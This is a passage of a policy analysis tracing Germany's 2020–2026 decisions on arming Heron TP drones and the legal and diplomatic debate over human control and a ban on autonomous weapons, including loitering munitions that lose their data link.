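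In September 2020, Die Linke asked the Bundestag to reject armed drones. Its motion, *Keine Ausrüstung der Bundeswehr mit bewaffneten Drohnen* (Neu, Pflüger and colleagues, 2020), cited the assessment that the coalition had promised in 2018. The ministry cited the same promise as a reason to go ahead, because it considered the assessment complete.

The request for missiles never reached a vote. The finance ministry had to forward it to the budget committee, but in December 2020 the ministry, led by the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, did not do so. The SPD's leaders had decided against the request for the reasons that Walter-Borjans and Mützenich gave in public.

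The refusal postponed the decision. On 15 April 2021 the Bundestag closed a petition against armed drones without granting it. The defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer of the CDU, kept campaigning for armed drones, according to The Defense Post's *German Defense Minister Continues to Campaign for Armed Drones*. She argued for them while thanking parliament for approving the Eurodrone, the larger aircraft that Germany is developing with France, Italy and Spain.

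German soldiers in Afghanistan would not have had an armed drone even without the delay. The ministry estimated that a request approved in December 2020 would have provided one at the end of 2021 at the earliest, and the last German troops left Afghanistan in June 2021. The ministry's best example, the rocket attack on Kunduz, therefore came from a mission that ended before the missiles could have arrived. The Bundeswehr stayed in Mali until late 2023, so the delay could have mattered there.

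### What the committees approved on 6 April 2022

After the election of September 2021, the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the FDP, and Scholz became chancellor. The three parties agreed to make it possible to arm drones within the four-year term, under binding and transparent conditions, and repeated that they rejected extrajudicial killing. The SPD and the Greens had opposed arming drones a year earlier, but the FDP had long demanded it, and they needed the FDP for a majority.

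Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 April, the Bundestag's defence and budget committees both voted to buy missiles for the Heron TP drones. Gareth Jennings (2022) quoted the Bundeswehr's announcement of the budget committee's approval, and Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs* reported the defence committee's approval. The purchase did not require a vote of the full Bundestag.

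The committees approved €152.6 million for 140 missiles, including training and maintenance. The Bundeswehr would fire 60 in training and keep 80 for possible use on missions, according to Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* (2022). Those 80 amount to 16 missiles for each of the five aircraft.

The type of missile is secret. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* named the state-owned Israeli company Rafael as the supplier, but the government has not confirmed this. The BMVg told parliament in 2020 that the Heron TP's crew could call off an attack with its weapons at any time and check the aiming point through a camera in the weapon.

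The governing parties set four conditions in a resolution accompanying the budget decision. Most resemble the draft principles that Kramp-Karrenbauer's ministry had published two years earlier.

| Condition of April 2022 | The ministry's draft of July 2020 |
|---|---|
| The Bundestag must expressly approve armed use for each mission | Armed use must stay within the task, area and capabilities that the Bundestag has approved |
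| Protecting soldiers is the guiding principle | Attacks are allowed on legitimate military targets in armed conflict, and otherwise generally only to avert a threat to life or limb |
| Operators work in the area of operations | A pilot in the area of operations steers the aircraft |
| Binding principles govern operations | The principles are a draft, with details to follow for each mission |

The 2020 draft also contained rules that got little attention. Planners had to consider the psychological effect on civilians of drones that stay overhead for long periods. After every strike, the crew had to record the damage from the air. If there were signs of civilian casualties, soldiers had to inspect the site on the ground as soon as it was safe.

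The CDU/CSU, now in opposition, welcomed the missiles but attacked the conditions. In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig* (2022), Thorsten Frei, who managed the group's parliamentary business, called the conditions a declaration of distrust in the Bundeswehr. He said parliament would take over operational control of the drone and explain the tactical use of weapons to the troops down to the last detail. He argued that this would make the drones unusable when soldiers needed them and could endanger lives.

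Deputies from the governing parties presented the decision as a way to look after the troops. Karsten Klein, an FDP member of the budget committee, spoke of "responsibility towards our soldiers". Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, the FDP chair of the defence committee, said she was delighted with a decision that would help defend German troops, according to dpa's *German lawmakers clear way for purchase of armed drones*. In these remarks, neither addressed Frei's complaint about control.

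As the table shows, a ministry under Frei's own party had proposed much of what he objected to, and none of the four conditions gives deputies a say in a single strike. His complaint is stronger in one narrower case. If the Bundestag sends a mission abroad with unarmed drones and the danger then grows, commanders have to wait for another vote before they can use missiles. But even without that condition, the ministry could not have armed the drones overnight, because a deployment also needs ammunition specialists and extra ground staff.

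### How much the war changed

News agencies linked the vote to the invasion. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) described a country "shaken by Russia's invasion of Ukraine", and Bloomberg described the purchase as part of a wider shift that included Scholz's new €100 billion fund for the Bundeswehr. The timing supports this link, since Scholz's finance ministry had held up the missile purchase in 2020 but his government bought the missiles six weeks after the invasion.

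However, the coalition had agreed to allow armed drones before the war, and the ministry had a plan for the missiles by 2020 at the latest. The decision had little to do with Ukraine. The Bundeswehr said in its announcement that the weapons would improve "the protection of soldiers on deployments abroad", an argument that came from the missions in Afghanistan and Mali. The governing parties wrote their conditions for such missions. A large, slow drone is poorly suited to fighting an army with modern air defences.

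The war therefore probably affected when the committees voted and how little resistance they met more than what they decided. Without the invasion, SPD and Green deputies who disliked the coalition's promise might have spent months arguing over the conditions, or might even have stalled until the next election, as the SPD had done in 2017. Such delays would have been very hard to defend in April 2022. On 1 June the defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, told the Bundestag that important decisions, including the arming of drones, had dragged on far too long (Bundesregierung 2022), but she did not mention that her own party, the SPD, had caused much of the delay.

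### Missiles, training and missions since the vote

In December 2022 the government told deputies in *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr* that it expected the first armed capability in mid-2024. It missed that date, partly because of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Bundeswehr temporarily handed its leased drones back to the Israeli air force, and its crews did not resume flight training at Tel Nof until April 2025, according to *Bundeswehr buys more huge strike drones from Israel* (2025). The ministry moved classroom and simulator training to Germany.

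Jennings's *Luftwaffe declares Heron TP ready for Germany-based operations* reports that military aviation officials certified the Heron TP as airworthy anywhere in the world, which allowed flights from Jagel, an air base in northern Germany. The certificate was for a reconnaissance drone and does not show that anyone had approved its weapons. In April 2025 the Heron TP began its first mission, watching the Baltic Sea for NATO to deter sabotage of undersea cables, according to March-Anzeiger's *Deutsche Heron-Drohne hat über Ostsee ersten Einsatz* (2025).

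Two months later, the drones at Jagel reportedly still had no missiles. *Bundeswehr buys more huge strike drones from Israel* put the contract for the 140 missiles at €43 million, less than a third of what the committees had approved. Both figures may be right, because the larger one includes training and maintenance. Militarnyi's *Germany Plans to Buy Israeli Heron TP Drones* reports that the ministry also planned to buy three more Heron TPs, which would bring the fleet to eight. These were meant to locate enemy radar and radio equipment and would carry no weapons.

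In autumn 2025 Die Linke asked which munition the ministry intended for the Heron TP and who would supply it. The government refused to answer, even in a classified document. It argued in *Rüstungsimporte aus Israel* (2025) that an enemy could adapt to the weapon, that it had promised the manufacturing country complete secrecy, and that such detailed questions amounted to "administrative over-control" by parliament. An enemy could exploit the details of a missile, but the warhead's explosive effect was central to the ministry's claim that the Heron TP would spare bystanders, and outsiders cannot check that claim without knowing which weapon it is.

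On 4 November 2026 the budget committee approved another purchase of weapons for the Heron TP. CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026) called it supplementary, which suggests that it adds to the 2022 order. It was one of six projects that together cost almost €1.5 billion, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) also listed the purchase among the six. None of the three reports gives a separate price for it or explains why the ministry needed more weapons.

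Four and a half years after the vote, CPM Defence Network still described armed use as about to become possible. Neither the government nor the Bundeswehr appears to have announced that the missiles are certified and ready. The government also does not seem to have published a binding version of the operational principles, although the governing parties had made one a condition. A binding version may exist as an internal order, but voters were promised transparent rules.

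No mission mandate appears to have allowed the armed use of drones either. In an April answer, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the Bundesregierung assured deputies that the Bundestag influences the rules for using weapons through the mandate it gives each armed mission. The government gave no example involving an armed drone.

In 2022 the Bundeswehr wanted the weapons to protect soldiers abroad, but by November 2026 the ministry was justifying them as a contribution to deterrence and the defence of the alliance. The conditions of 2022 do not fit this new purpose well. A rule that crews must work in the area of operations made sense for a camp in Mali, but it is unclear what it would require of a crew at a base in Germany flying a drone over the Baltic.

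The Eurodrone is supposed to replace the Heron TP. On 19 May 2022, six weeks after the vote on the missiles, the budget committee resolved that the Eurodrone will also carry weapons. In December 2022 the German government planned to have 21 Eurodrones ready for operations in 2032 and to extend the Heron TP lease until then. On that timetable, the budget committee will receive the request for the Eurodrone's weapons in 2027 or 2028. The government saw no need for equipment to protect the Eurodrone against enemy attack.

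## Whether autonomous weapons should be banned

When the governing parties set conditions for the Heron TP in 2022, they assumed that a soldier would decide when to fire. An autonomous weapon selects its own target, and much of the legal dispute about banning such weapons concerns who would be responsible for an attack that broke the law.

### Who answers for the attack?

Petermann and Grünwald took the argument from Altmann's group, which had drawn on the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Its premise is that somebody in a military chain of action must bear responsibility for an attack and face punishment if it was unlawful. If a fully autonomous combat aircraft kills people it should have spared, the candidates for responsibility are the programmer, the officer who sent the aircraft, and the machine.

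The 2011 report addresses the programmer's responsibility only by citing Sparrow, who had argued that programmers cannot answer for choices they could neither predict nor control, and it discusses the officer's responsibility in more detail. When an ordinary weapon misses, the harm is unintended but results from an attack the officer planned. An autonomous weapon searches for targets and can change them, so it may start a course of events the officer never planned, and on this argument it would then be wrong to blame the officer. The machine did cause the deaths, but it cannot consciously weigh alternatives, act out of duty or be punished. Altmann's group concluded that the law of war does not allow fully autonomous weapons without a "man in the loop".

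The group also raised an objection to its own argument. If the officer could have foreseen that the attack would become unlawful, he should not have launched the weapon and is answerable for launching it.

This objection closes much of the responsibility gap. An officer who sends a machine into a town without knowing what it will attack has arguably foreseen enough to be blamed. That leaves harm that even a careful officer could not have expected, which ordinary weapons also cause, for instance when a missile's steering fails. The argument therefore makes a good case for requiring commanders to know what a weapon will do, but a weaker one for banning every weapon that picks its own target.

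*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a 23-page study by the Bundestag's research service, reached a different conclusion from Altmann's group. The service completed it on 6 November for a single deputy, and it gives its authors' view, not parliament's. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quoted its main findings before the Bundestag had published it. According to the study, autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves, but the result of an attack must comply with humanitarian law whether a person or a machine decides to attack. How much human intervention this takes depends mainly on the state of the technology and the particular weapon's capabilities. The law does not specify which decisions a person must take part in, or to what extent.

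The study lists responsibility as one of five criteria for effective human control, along with understanding the system, being able to predict its behaviour, monitoring it, and having a real chance to intervene. It also warns that autonomous weapons reach their limits when the law requires a complex judgement on the spot. The main difference is that Altmann's group held that no attack is lawful unless a person can be held responsible for it, while the research service looked first at whether the attack itself complies with the rules.

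The study describes existing law, so it is not an argument against a new treaty. If the law does not specify where a person must take part, people who want such a rule have a reason to negotiate a treaty.

### TAB's second report

TAB returned to the subject in October 2020 with *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl 2020). Grünwald and Kehl described an autonomous weapon as one that carries out missions with little or no outside human control and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in complex, changing surroundings. They did not offer this as a strict definition. Many people assume that the definition will also settle what a treaty would ban, they explained, so governments tend to propose definitions that suit their own interests.

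They found that no weapon was yet autonomous in the strict sense, though some came close. The Israeli Harpy drone, developed in the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals, locates their source and dives onto it. The British Brimstone missile can in principle look for targets on its own, using stored signatures. In 2020, a ban on strictly autonomous weapons would not have required any army to give up a weapon, but a ban on all weapons that find their own targets would have covered some that armies had owned for decades.

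Grünwald and Kehl also moved away from the phrase on which the argument of 2011 had ended. People often claim that it is enough if a human triggers the weapon, the "human in the loop". The two authors considered this far too crude to settle who is responsible when people work with increasingly intelligent machines. Many campaign groups and some states prefer "meaningful human control", which sets three conditions:

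- the operator has adequate information about the attack's aim, effects and context;
- a person starts the attack by an active step;
- those who plan and carry out the attack can be held to account for its consequences.

The United States rejects this standard and speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement can sometimes make an attack faster and more precise.

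Grünwald and Kehl examined three approaches to arms control: confidence-building measures, export controls, and binding regulation or a ban. Confidence-building measures are the easiest to agree on because governments can exchange information without first settling a definition, but they do not prohibit any weapons. Export controls can slow the spread of a weapon but do not restrain a state that builds its own. Only binding regulation or a ban would bind the states that develop such weapons, and the dispute over definitions matters most for this option.

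The report also set out two ways forward for Germany. The first was to pursue every possibility within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus. The second was to widen the effort beyond the CCW.

### What German governments promised to ban

Successive coalitions promised to work for a ban, but the weapon they described changed.

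| Source | Weapons rejected | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition agreement of 2013 (CDU/CSU and SPD) | Fully automated weapons that take the decision to use them away from people | Work to outlaw them under international law |
| Coalition agreement of 2018 (CDU/CSU and SPD) | Autonomous weapons that are beyond human control | Outlaw them worldwide |
| Coalition agreement of 2021 (SPD, Greens and FDP) | Lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control | Actively promote outlawing them internationally |
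| Government answer of April 2026 (CDU/CSU and SPD) | Fully autonomous weapons that are beyond human control | Work internationally for a ban |

The 2013 wording concerns who decides to use the weapon, so it would probably cover a machine that picks its own target and attacks it. The later versions concern whether people still have the weapon at their disposal, and in 2021 the parties added "entirely". A soldier who switches a weapon on, confines it to an area and can switch it off has not entirely lost control of it, even if the weapon selects every target itself. The narrower pledge is also easier to keep, because few armed forces would want a weapon they could not control at all.

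In that April answer, the coalition that took office in 2025 distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants a ban on the last group and international rules for systems with autonomous functions. The scheme is coherent, but the answer does not define "under human control", the phrase that determines which weapons the ban would cover.

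The government did not settle the question that Altmann's group had raised either. Deputies from the far-right AfD asked who would be responsible under international law if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians. The government replied that this could only be assessed case by case. The deputies also asked what it had learned from the years of argument over armed drones. The government answered that the armed forces needed AI-supported weapons and referred the deputies to its general assurance that the Bundeswehr obeys the law.

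### The Bundeswehr's AI concept

In the summer of 2026, the defence ministry gave a fuller account of human control in its AI concept, a 46-page framework for the use of artificial intelligence. According to Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, the ministry wrote that Germany had committed itself to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of weapons, and that human control is not the same as human interaction. Under this distinction, a weapon can count as controlled even when nobody is interacting with it.

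The ministry gave Eckert two examples. In one, a person releases a ship's defence system, which then fights incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction so that isolated soldiers can be rescued. A spokeswoman said that the decision to use military force stays with people, but would not say which steps of an attack a person must always decide.

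Autonomous fire is easier to justify for defending a ship than for suppressive fire, because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to react and there are few bystanders on the open sea. The Bundeswehr has accepted the same reasoning on land since it bought the MANTIS gun system. Suppressive fire is aimed at places where people are, to keep them from shooting back. While it lasts, someone may surrender or a civilian may try to get away. A soldier who is watching can stop firing, but if nobody is watching, the weapon has to recognise the change itself, which is the kind of on-the-spot judgement that the research service's study warned about. Suppressive fire would be a less troubling example if it lasted only a short time and covered a small area that soldiers had already checked, but the ministry's reply, as Eckert reports it, gave no such limits.

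Eckert sees the concept as a retreat from the government's position in 2020, when it told Die Linke that a person must decide on, control and answer for the use of an autonomous system. The change is real, though perhaps smaller than he suggests. The 2020 statement concerned the deployment "as such", with its limits and conditions, and a commander who sets those limits in advance could satisfy it. Both the government then and the ministry now say that the decision to use lethal force must remain with people. The difference is that the ministry now says openly how much a machine might do after that decision.

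The Bundeswehr (2026) gave the public a simpler explanation on its website in August, saying that people would go on making the important decisions and that AI would support them. This leaves open whether choosing an individual target is an important decision. In November the government told deputies that armed unmanned systems must meet the same legal requirements as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). This correctly states existing law, but it gives an officer little help in deciding how long a machine may act alone.

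A paper for the KAS, a foundation close to the CDU, argues that a clear, official national position would help Germany deal with worried citizens, work with its allies and gain influence in Geneva. According to the paper, it is undisputed in Germany that the country should use the opportunities of autonomous weapons while keeping human control. The AI concept supplies part of such a position, but it does not list the decisions that only people may take, so allies and critics can still read it in different ways.

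### The failure in Geneva

Eckert reports that German delegates to the CCW talks also argued against requiring permanent, direct human control. This position is consistent with the AI concept and with the ban the government says it wants, because that ban would not cover a weapon that people control without constantly supervising it.

The expert group on autonomous weapons held the last session of its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The 128 states in the convention negotiated through the night and agreed on a non-binding text that could have led to treaty negotiations once the review conference met in November. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, wrote that the United States and Russia had pressed for softer wording until late in the night, and that the United States wanted room for manoeuvre above all on human judgement.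 Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that changes made in the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work. She objected to the weaker definition of an autonomous weapon and to weaker safeguards for civilians.

Fersen wants only humans to handle every step in the use of military force. In MOZ's *KI-Expertin*, Jutta Weber, an AI expert who considers ethical warfare with autonomous weapons hardly possible, called for clear limits on AI weapons. Fersen's principle, taken literally, would rule out the ship's defence system, which Weber's limits could leave in service.

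Die Linke tabled motion 21/9071 in the Bundestag days before the November conference. It asked the government to work internationally for a legally binding ban and for regulation of autonomous weapons, as the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) reports. The government also says it wants a ban and rules, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. They could still disagree about where the ban should begin and whether the rules for other systems should be binding. The government's April answer did not address the second point.

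The review conference ended in the week before 24 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block such a mandate no matter how many others want one.

This leaves the second route in TAB's 2020 report, a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way. Germany joined both treaties, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might well bind the Bundeswehr but not a likely opponent. A government that justifies its new weapons by the need to deter Russia therefore has a strong reason to hesitate, but less reason to oppose rules that Germany says it already follows.

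### A loitering munition that loses its data link

While diplomats met in Geneva, the Bundeswehr was preparing to use weapons for which these distinctions matter. The budget committee approved the purchase of loitering munitions in February 2026, and tactical trials began in November. On 22 November, soldiers from a German tank brigade in Lithuania prepared to launch an HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, during an exercise. In its April answer, the government said NATO's ability to defend itself and deter attack was essential to security, and named AI-supported loitering munitions as one means to that end.

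When the research service's study became public two days later, some media reports presented it as a warning about these drones. Wiegold objected that the study deals with autonomous weapons in general. He said the Bundeswehr's munition works under human supervision. Its software does much of the target finding and assignment, and the operator confirms or approves the steps. The difficult case is when an enemy jams the radio link and the drone flies the last stretch to its target alone.

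A short section of the study covers weapons that lose the link to their operator. It reports several limits, mostly as others' demands rather than settled law. The table applies these limits to two invented cases. In the first, the operator has confirmed a particular rocket launcher as the target, and the link fails ten seconds before impact. In the second, the link fails while the drone is still circling, and its software keeps searching for anything that resembles a launcher.

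| Limit | Launcher already confirmed | Drone still searching |
|---|---|---|
| Target: one specific target identified in advance, no general profile | Met | Not met |
| Area: a very small radius after the link fails | Met, if the drone can only continue its approach | Met only if software confines it to a small area |
| Time: a very short period, then it shuts down or returns safely | Met | Doubtful if it can circle for many minutes |
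| Predictability: known behaviour under jamming, sensor failure and unexpected conditions | Depends on tests, for example with smoke or a similar vehicle nearby | Much harder to show |

In the first case the operator can no longer call off the attack. If a civilian car stops beside the launcher in those ten seconds, nobody can save its passengers. The same is true of an artillery shell in flight, and the law does not forbid artillery for that reason. The officer still has to judge before the launch whether civilians are likely to appear. According to the study, an attack without continuous supervision is conceivable if it is limited in time and space, if events in the area are sufficiently predictable, and if people can establish beforehand that it will probably comply with the law.

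Frank Sauer, of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, concluded from this that loitering munitions raise no problem of control if soldiers use them correctly. Sauer has worked as an expert in the CCW talks. He also hosts a podcast with Wiegold, who quoted him and disclosed the connection. Their reading fits the first case well, but it depends on correct use, because the same drone with different settings could fall under the second.

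The argument of Altmann's group gives no reason to condemn the first attack either. The officer's side chose the launcher and the drone cannot switch targets, so a person can be held responsible for the result. In the second case the software chooses the target, and the group would object. Under the foreseeability reply, the officer who let the drone keep searching would then be to blame.

Under the government's definitions, the first drone remains under human control even though nobody is interacting with it, and the ban Germany seeks would not cover it. The second drone is harder to classify because the ministry has refused to say which decisions are reserved for people. The ministry could call it controlled, since a person launched it and perhaps set its boundaries, but the drone is searching for a target that nobody has approved.

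Supporters of meaningful human control could accept the first attack if the operator understood the situation and actively approved the target. They would have good grounds to reject the second. Fersen's principle seems to exclude both, since software steers the final approach, but on that reading it would also exclude many guided missiles already in service. Whether Die Linke's ban would cover either drone would depend on the definition in the treaty.

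A designer could avoid the problem by making the drone crash or destroy itself whenever the link fails, as the study says partly autonomous weapons usually do. But an enemy with a jammer could then stop every attack, and a falling drone with a live warhead may hurt people. The Bundeswehr therefore has a military reason to let the drone continue its approach without the link once somebody has confirmed the target.

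The confirmation is therefore the most important step, and it happens while the link still works. An operator who has a few seconds to approve a target that software has found and labelled may just trust the software. In 2015, Dickow had expected such creeping automation. The deputy who commissioned the study had asked when a person's part in the decision amounts to real control, and a working radio link does not guarantee that control. Rules that deal only with lost links would not cover an operator who approves every target the software suggests.
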